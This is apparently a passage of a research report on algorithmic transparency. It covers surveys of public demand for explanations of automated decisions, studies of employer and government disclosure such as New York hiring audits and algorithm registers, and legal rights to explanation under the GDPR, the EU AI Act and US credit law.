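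In Pew Research Center's survey *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 16 per cent of American adults said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37 per cent said that none had, and 46 per cent were not sure. Of those who said yes, 22 per cent felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it, which is less than 4 per cent of all adults. Nobody checked the answers against medical records, so some of those who said no may be wrong.

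### What people ask for when it costs nothing

Large majorities want openness when a survey question doesn't ask them to give anything up for it. In the Pew survey, 72 per cent called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI and let them tick as many answers as they liked. Laws and regulations came first with 72 per cent, followed by procedures for appealing against a decision with 65 per cent, while 61 per cent ticked information on how a system had reached a decision about them. In the first round, two years earlier, 62 per cent had ticked laws and 59 per cent appeals.

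The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people what concerned them about particular uses of AI. For loan decisions, 57 per cent were concerned about relying too heavily on the technology instead of professional judgement, as were 60 per cent for welfare decisions. For both uses, 54 per cent were concerned about a lack of transparency in how decisions are made.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured how much people value explanations in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In the first of their seven studies, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between the half of participants who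 read that the AI made the decision and the half who read that it only advised a person. An operator that says its software only advises staff should therefore not expect people to care less about the reasons.

In further studies, people cared more about explanations when more was at stake and when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines during a shortage. Lending and hiring decisions often meet both conditions.

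### Choosing between accuracy and an explanation

A wish that costs nothing is weak evidence of what people would give up for it, so some researchers force a choice. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the first round of the British survey, told participants that AI often aims to be faster and more accurate than a person, but that nobody may be able to explain its decisions. Participants then chose one of four statements:

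- The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation.
- Sometimes an explanation should be given, even if the decision becomes less accurate.
- An explanation should always be given, even if all decisions become less accurate.
- Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

When the institutes repeated the question in 2024, only 8 per cent put accuracy first. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 62 per cent thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, a figure that combines the last two statements. Of all respondents, 37 per cent, the largest group, wanted humans to decide and so rejected the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. That leaves about 25 per cent who would accept less accurate AI in every case to get explanations. In the first round, these two shares were 31 and 22 per cent.

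Nussberger and colleagues made participants trade accuracy against explainability. For five uses, including hiring and insurance claims, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. In a sample of 1,344 people that matched the American population by age, race and gender, the average answer leaned towards accuracy. It leaned very slightly further when more was at stake, which was also when people valued explanations most.

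The overall preference was modest too. Dividing the test statistic that the researchers report by the square root of the number of answers gives the distance between the average answer and the midpoint:

$$\frac{19.00}{\sqrt{6720}}\approx 0.23 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

Because the distance is so small, many answers must have fallen on the side of explanation. The wording may also have favoured accuracy, since the instructions defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes. Nussberger and colleagues concede that mentioning mistakes may have swayed people. One end of the slider was also an AI that was not accurate at all, which hardly anyone would want for allocating vaccines.

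A citizens' jury gives people more time to think than a survey does. Organisers recruit a small cross-section of the public, who hear expert witnesses for several days, discuss the question and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, which met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, who received £500 for their time. For each of four decisions, they chose between three systems. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation.

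| Decision | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial) | System C (none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons explain much of the difference. In the stroke case, they thought that accurate diagnoses save lives and that doctors do not normally explain how they reach them. For recruitment, they saw little point in extra accuracy because a job may have no single best candidate, while feedback would help rejected candidates improve. In criminal justice, they doubted that AI could judge something as complicated as whether a person will reoffend. They also suspected the data of bias and wanted people to be able to challenge the result.

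One juror compared the kidney decision to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". The comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney better than one who is still waiting. Nussberger's participants did not learn the outcome of the decisions they rated, so neither study covers what people want to know after a refusal. Kizilcec's experiment with student grades suggests that the outcome matters.

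The votes are weaker evidence of a contrast between medical and other decisions than they appear. For the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker at a stroke charity. For the other two cases, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but from nobody whom a system might reject. The recruitment vote also differed by city, with 14 of 18 jurors in Coventry choosing System B and the Manchester jurors splitting evenly between the three systems.

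Still, the juries suggest that other results may conflict because people have no one general preference between accuracy and explanation that a single question could measure. Even within hiring, opinions depend on the tool. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*, the ICO found in 2026 that the public sees value in software that filters CVs but is warier of online behavioural assessments. Those assessments resemble the personality tests Kyle Behm had to take.

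"Explanation" also means something different in each study. For the juries, a full explanation meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, as with a points table. A partial one meant knowing which facts mattered but not how, much like the reasons in an American refusal letter. Nussberger's participants had to imagine an AI whose decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, and the British survey did not define the word. Nobody in these studies had to use an explanation before saying how much they wanted one. In Xuan's experiment, people did have to use one, and they often drew conclusions it did not support.

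In all three studies, people had to choose between accuracy and explanations, but operators do not always face that choice. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, and where they are, these results do not support using an opaque model. None of the choices concerned loans.

### Differences between groups

In the Pew survey, 25 per cent of Americans with a postgraduate degree said that a provider had used AI in their care, compared with 11 per cent of those with a high school education or less. The two groups were about equally likely to be unsure, but 43 per cent of the less educated group answered no, compared with 27 per cent of the postgraduates. If providers use AI about equally in the care of both groups, many people with less education wrongly believe that it was not used in theirs, and they have less reason to ask than people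 who are unsure.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey in Britain, 63 per cent of the public were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 68 per cent of people on low incomes and 69 per cent of those with few digital skills. These gaps are small, although the researchers think their sample contained too few digitally excluded people. Even after they allowed for age, education and other characteristics, people on low incomes were more likely to feel that their concerns about a technology outweighed its benefits.

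A racial or ethnic group's worry about automated decisions is a poor guide to how much disclosure its members will ask for. In Britain, 71 per cent of black respondents were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, compared with 59 per cent of all respondents. Only 198 black people took part, so the 71 per cent figure could easily be off by six points or more. In the United States, 64 per cent of black adults wanted a healthcare provider to tell them about using AI to make a diagnosis, compared with 86 per cent of white adults.

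Age matters more consistently. In both rounds of the British survey, older people tended to choose the statement that humans should make the decisions and explain them, while people under 35 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if that reduces accuracy.

There is little evidence for comparing countries. Nussberger's representative samples in the United States and Britain rated the importance of explanations almost identically, averaging 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. Both countries are rich and English-speaking, and the researchers warn against extending their conclusions to other countries.

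### Information that people want to exist but do not expect to read

What people say they want is a poor guide to what they will use. BritainThinks examined this gap in 2021 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. Over four weeks, 32 people with varied backgrounds and levels of trust in institutions took part in online tasks and video discussions. They considered software used in parking, police work and recruitment for public-sector jobs, and helped design notices about it.

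At the start, hardly any participants knew that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set English school-leavers' grades in 2020. After learning more, they still expected to look up information about an algorithm only if they had a problem with it, but they wanted every category of information to be public somewhere, "especially if they think they have been unfairly dealt with", as one woman over 65 put it. They expected journalists and researchers to read it and report problems.

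The participants sorted the information into two tiers. For high-risk uses, they wanted the authority to tell the people affected what the algorithm does, why the authority uses it, and how to find out more or ask a question, including offline. Everything else could go on a website, with technical details the least important. Of the four layers of visibility, they put existence first and the general rules last. They also gave priority to a first step towards contesting a decision. The study covered information about systems, so it does not show how participants would have ranked the reasons for a decision about themselves.

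The ICO's *Public Attitudes Survey on Information Rights 2025* (2025) found that digitally disengaged people were significantly less aware of their data rights, such as the right to see their own file, than the online population. Awareness had risen among people online but not in this group. A website would therefore reach digitally disengaged people less well, and they would depend most on a letter or a sign.

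The British government has since built a public register much like the one the participants had in mind, with 125 entries by the spring of 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. BritainThinks had predicted that publishing such information would do little for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. The Government Digital Service, which runs the register, lists among its achievements for March 2026 an analysis of how well the published entries increase understanding and trust. The service says the analysis gave it insights for future work, but its progress page does not include the findings.

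Analysing the entries could show whether they are complete and readable. Finding out whether they help anybody understand or trust the government more would require questioning readers and counting how many people open an entry when a letter mentions it and when none does. Even a register that the public doesn't read could serve the purpose BritainThinks' participants gave it, if public bodies publish enough for a journalist to spot a problem.

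## Field studies of what operators disclose

Journalists can spot a problem only if operators publish information, and researchers have studied how much they disclose. Most of these studies concern either New York City's requirement that employers publish tests of their hiring software or rules by which several governments require their own agencies to disclose which automated systems they use.

### A search for hiring audits in New York

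Local Law 144 has applied in New York City since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats men and women and different racial groups every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines are between 500 and 1,500 dollars per violation per day.

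Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what a job seeker could find. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, along with the employers' pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed. In total they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

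The true share could be higher or lower. Students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. On the other hand, the list of employers included some whose audits the researchers had already found in a trial search. Most of the firms on the list hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

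The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers an employer only if the tool's output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and CV 30 per cent each must publish an audit, while one that uses the same tool but weights all three equally need not. Nobody outside the companies can see these weights.

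An employer may also have no such tool, or still be waiting for an auditor. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for cases where someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 firms that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Lawyers quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* had heard the same from clients, who reasoned that their staff had enough say in each decision to exempt them.

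### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports included about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to manage job applications. Some of that software may only store CVs, so these figures do not show how many companies should have published an audit.

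The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group}}.$$

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of any size and keep using the tool.

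Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the audits leave them out of the ratio. Suppose another 50 people applied to the employer in our example without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were men, the tool advanced 40 per cent of each sex and the ratio is 1. If the 10 it advanced were men and the 40 it rejected were women, the ratio is 0.52. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often push tools below 0.8.

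They also object that the audits don't measure what employers do with the tools. When a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio is a perfect 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 scorers could still interview 16 men and 4 women.

Nearly all the published results look good. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

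An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The fine for a single violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that relies on the published audit could cost much more. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

### Enforcement that depends on complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. An applicant who never received a notice has no reason to complain, and the department received very few complaints about hiring tools, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

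The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, which were published in December 2025. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits.

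The auditors read public documents, so secrecy does not explain the difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations.

### Lists of government systems

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that government bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in 2020. In the summer of 2026, the national register of the United States had 3,611 entries, the Netherlands' had 1,507 and Britain's had 133, according to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das and Ahmed, 2026) reports 409 entries in Canada's register, which appeared in November 2025. These totals cannot show which government uses the most software,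 because some countries list systems and others list projects or individual uses.

Britain has made its register of algorithmic tools compulsory for central government. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had met their target of publishing records of all the in-scope tools they had identified by that March. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, although they also have a duty to report.

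Das and Guha checked how complete some registers are by comparing them with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate collection of European examples:

| Country | Systems in the European collection | Of these, matched in the national register |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 65 | 48 (74 per cent) |
| France | 80 | 17 (21 per cent) |
| Netherlands | 168 | 9 (5 per cent) |
| Britain | 135 | 6 (4 per cent) |

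Not all the unmatched systems are omissions. The lists may give the same system different names, and the European collection contains many pilot projects, whereas 91 per cent of the Dutch entries are systems in use. Even so, the Dutch or British government may be using a system that its register does not list.

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on what algorithm registers leave out. Nieuwenhuizen (2024) found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no algorithms. Cath and Jansen found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, so people subject to those systems could not look them up there.

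Dutch watchdogs told Nieuwenhuizen that the register's information was of limited use to them. Only 5 per cent of the entries included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Internationally, Das and Guha found that most registers name the system, describe it and identify the body responsible. They found a field for risks only in the Dutch and American registers, and a field for appeals only in the American one. But American agencies filled in only 55 per cent of the available fields on average, the lowest share of any register.

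### Entries that change without explanation

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) tracks inventory entries over time. The inventory grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 3,611 for 2025. Entries have no permanent identification number, so the researchers matched them by title, description and office, linking 1,332 uses across the last two editions.

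Agencies have to answer more questions about uses they class as "high-impact", including whether people can appeal. The linked uses included 272 that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, agencies did not class 44 of these as high-impact, so they did not have to answer the additional questions about them. The rules did not require a reason for 28 of the 44 changes, and agencies gave none for 18.

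When agencies had to give a reason, they often used stock wording. The Justice Department justified 32 classifications with the same sentence. PATTERN, a score for the risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 edition because one office of the department classed it as high-impact and another did not.

The Department of Homeland Security used the Hurricane Score to help review individual cases and acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for someone. In its 2024 entry for the score, the department listed false positives and bias as risks and described an established process for contesting an outcome. In the 2025 entry, it listed only false positives as a risk, no longer included country of origin among the facts the score used, and stated that the law ruled out an appeal. It did not explain these changes, so a reader cannot tell whether it altered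 the score or only the description.

Gerchick and colleagues repeatedly saw New York employers post a new audit at the web address of the old one, which causes a similar problem. An applicant who suspects in 2026 that software wrongly rejected her in 2024 needs the 2024 audit, which may no longer be available.

### What Australian agencies publish

*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes a test that Australia's information regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), ran in October 2025. Its staff made simple searches on the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions, to see whether an ordinary person could find out if an agency was automating decisions.

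Of the 23 agencies, four disclosed that they used automated decision-making, but none of the four was clear about how. Another nine mentioned automated decision-making without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on it.

The 19 agencies that disclosed no use may have had nothing to disclose, since agencies permitted to automate decisions do not have to do so. But unlike Wright and colleagues, the OAIC looked for outside evidence, such as news articles and independent reviews, and found that at least two of the 19 probably did automate decisions. One agency stated on its website that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight, but did not mention there that software calculated fees in its online portal.

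Since February 2025, most Australian agencies have also had to publish a statement about their use of AI. *AI transparency in government leaderboard*, by the law firm Mallesons, reports that only 60 per cent met the deadline. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) later assessed the statements for ADM+S, a research centre, in *AI Transparency in Practice*. According to the centre's summary, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), very few were available through a clear, direct link, and some did not meet the official standard. The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that they thought the requirement might cover, although the government considered them exempt.

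The researchers recommended publishing all statements in one place. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* now mentions a central register. Even a complete set of statements would miss many automated decisions, because the statements are about AI. The OAIC quotes the Attorney-General's Department as saying that most automated decisions in the federal government come from relatively simple rules, such as a formula for calculating a payment. A new rule will cover some of these decisions from 10 December 2026, when, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, privacy policies must disclose when a computer program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people.

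### How much of this reaches an affected person

None of these disclosures gives a person the reasons for her own result, which a public document could hardly contain. They differ in how much they reveal about the other three layers of visibility:

| Disclosure | Existence | General rules | Means to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York notices | Yes, for the job she applies for | What the tool assesses | She may ask for another process, but the employer can usually refuse |
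| New York audits | That the employer uses a tool | Selection rates by sex and race | None |
| British and Dutch registers | That an agency uses a system | A description; in the Dutch register also risks and legal basis | Varies by entry |
| American inventory | That an agency uses a system | A description; for some uses also risks | Whether an appeal exists, for high-impact uses |
| Australian websites | At 4 of 23 agencies | Some examples | Little or nothing |
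| Australian AI statements | That an agency uses AI | General remarks | Little or nothing |

The New York notice is the only one of these disclosures tied to a particular application. A claimant can learn from a register that her agency uses a risk score, but not whether it was used on her. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, partly addresses this by mentioning automation in the privacy notices people see when they provide their data.

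Disclosures about general rules are also much less detailed than SCHUFA's points table. Only three of the notices that Wright and colleagues found mentioned the types of data the software collected and used. A regulator can use an impact ratio to spot a biased tool, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from it whether the tool misjudged her.

### Reasons for holding back

Unclear scope is the reason operators give most often in these studies, and it is sometimes a fair one. Before its review, the OAIC's guidelines did not tell agencies that they had to publish their use of automated decisions. European registers face a related problem with the definition of AI. Peljto and colleagues note that European Commission guidelines list linear and logistic regression, two simple ways of weighting and adding up facts, as examples of systems that are not AI. If registers adopt that definition, an agency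 could leave out a simple points score that decides who gets a benefit, even though such software would be the easiest to explain to people.

Governments also cite security. The British government is still working out how to balance openness against threats such as cyberattacks, and the EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems will have a non-public section for police, migration, asylum and border control. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published threshold can help a fraudster. But learning only that an agency uses a risk score seems less likely to help criminals, who would probably assume it anyway.

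Cost and office routine may explain more of the gaps than secrecy does. Das, Vashistha and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89 per cent of the answers that newly appeared, and another accounted for 84 per cent of those that disappeared. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped answering some questions about nearly all of its uses at once, including questions it had answered in detail the year before. An agency hiding particular systems would be more likely to leave gaps scattered among the sensitive ones. The department later filled in most of its missing answers on managing risks.

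### What disclosure rules have brought to light

Disclosure rules have made public many systems that outsiders would have struggled to find. Before agencies had to report their uses of AI, researchers counted 157 in the American federal government in 2020. The 2025 inventory lists more than twenty times as many. Much of the increase must come from agencies using more AI, but nobody has measured how much comes from better reporting. Even so, the entries contain details that researchers could hardly have collected from outside, such as the Hurricane Score's use of country of origin. The department retired that score in July 2026, but there is no evidence that publicity was the reason.

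New York City publishes a yearly report on its agencies' algorithmic tools. The latest one listed a record number, according to a spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). But the city relies on agencies to report the tools they use, so the list can grow and still have gaps, and the total does not show how many tools are missing.

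Disclosure rules can also change what operators do before anyone reads the disclosures. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, because of the law there. New York applicants were therefore not assessed by the tool, but they may now face a recruiter who doesn't have to be audited for bias. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in a register entry made Dutch officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

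A register entry can also give outsiders a place to start. Das, Vashistha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which de Troya and colleagues used algorithm registers, with the help of other people, to map how systems work in practice. The mapping revealed problems that the register entry had not, such as wrongful refusals of benefits.

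## What the law entitles people to be told

A claimant whose benefits a faulty system has stopped may find that system in a register, but the entry will not tell her why it stopped hers. For that she needs a right to ask. In the EU, the main one comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to companies and public bodies alike, whether their software follows hand-written rules or a learned model. Four of its articles matter here:

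- Under Articles 13 and 14, an operator must tell people on its own initiative if it makes automated decisions about them. Article 13 covers data that people supply themselves, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau.
- Under Article 15, people can ask for a copy of their data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.
- Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Operators may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law allows them or the person has explicitly agreed. An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person bring in a human, give her side and contest the decision.

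The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers. An operator whose staff make the final decision can therefore argue that it owes no such explanation. Whether it does can depend largely on what counts as a decision and how much a human is involved in making it.

### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU ruled in OQ's case that a score itself counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under that test, a score can be a decision for one applicant and not for another. Our applicant's 723 led to an automatic refusal, so SCHUFA made a decision about her. If she had scored 760, a caseworker would have reviewed her file, and whether the score was a decision would depend on how heavily the caseworker relied on it. She has no way of seeing how the score was used.

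The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. According to the law firm Michalsons, it sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three later rulings. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025, and a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations that November. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

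A lender can stay outside Article 22 by having an employee make each decision. The Dutch data protection authority argued in a 2025 draft that such an employee must have real power to overrule the software and must do so when warranted. Even an employee who meets that standard may miss the model's mistakes, as participants in the experiments on AI advice often did. The applicant would then have a human review of uncertain value and a weaker claim to an explanation.

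### A refusal over ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, claiming that it had to protect a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

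CK still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and the court appointed an expert, who thought that the bureau should disclose at least:

- the data about CK that it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
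- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these answers.

The CJEU settled a long argument about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding, but the judges found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, reasoning that people cannot contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and intelligibly, however complex its system is, so neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

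The judges also suggested that a national court might accept, as an explanation, a statement of how far different data about the person would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual, which serves the purpose of the right badly because it is weak evidence that a decision was wrong. Our applicant could learn from a counterfactual that the bank inquiries were why she was refused the loan, but not that her address date was wrong.

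Refused applicants would get more help from a different part of Article 15, the right to a copy of their personal data. The judges pointed out that people can use this copy to check whether their data are correct. CK could also demand the profile that the phone company had relied on, and an explanation of why it differed from the favourable score she had received. Refused applicants should therefore ask for their data as well as the logic behind the decision.

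Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country may not decide this in advance for all cases. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Before the ruling, a company could withhold its reasons and wait for someone to sue. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how companies must consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities. Under the CJEU's ruling, CK may also have to rely on a judge's word that the explanation is accurate. Her final ruling dated from 2019, but in February 2025 the Vienna court still had to apply the CJEU's answer to her case.

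### The fine against Uber

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns Uber drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. In 2020 a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

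In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the authority found that no human had taken part in decisions that stopped drivers from earning, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about those decisions. PPC Land notes that the authority did not publish how much of the fine was for each breach, so the case doesn't show how large the fine for failing to inform drivers would have been on its own.

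Uber has appealed, disputing both the facts and the amount of the fine. Sterling (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also argues that few drivers were affected, as it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber says in Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) that it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

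The figure of 126 covers only one of the two practices in one year, and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Uber's denial about permanent deactivations matters more, because if the court accepts it, most of the case will depend on whether a short suspension affects a driver seriously enough to fall under Article 22. For a driver who lives on the fares, losing a few days' income is probably serious enough.

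Uber's fine may also be reduced or annulled. It is about 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent, but PPC Land cites an analysis that found close to 40 per cent of the value of all GDPR fines annulled or under challenge. Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right with a list of conditions under which operators may automate decisions. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating this, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

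### Article 86 and the date it starts

The EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation, which applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for an explanation if an operator made a decision about her based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and she must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

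Article 86 of the AI Act would help an applicant whose file went to a caseworker. Unlike the GDPR, it covers only AI, and under the Commission's guidelines a points table like SCHUFA's might not count as AI. It does not apply where another EU law already gives a person the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, including Article 113, which sets the dates when its provisions start to apply. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that the EU postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

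In practice, people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to rely on Article 86. It covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed. Until those rules apply, an operator can argue that no system on the Annex III list is yet high-risk in law. A person could reply that Article 86 identifies its systems by that list, which is already public. But Section 1 also exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category, and the annex alone does not show which ones remain, so the operator's reading seems stronger.

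Operators have to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them, but that duty is in Section 3 and is also postponed, so anyone who invoked Article 86 now would have to find out about the system on their own. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply to systems on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If that exception extends to Article 86, a bank could keep using a system it bought in 2026 for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act.

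The delay mainly hurts people whose refusal a human signed after reading a score from software. People refused by software alone lose little, because they can rely on the GDPR.

### Britain, California and American lenders

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. EU law forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, while Britain now generally allows them but keeps the stricter approach for sensitive data such as health records. The operator must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it.

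From January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. A business must notify people before it uses such technology and generally let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a person who can change the decision. People can also ask what the technology was for, how it processed their data and what the outcome was. The business may leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator, as it would have to in the EU. The rules will matter less for bank loans than for jobs, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial law already covers.

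The most important American rule on credit decisions comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender has to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule applies whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a nominal human reviewer.

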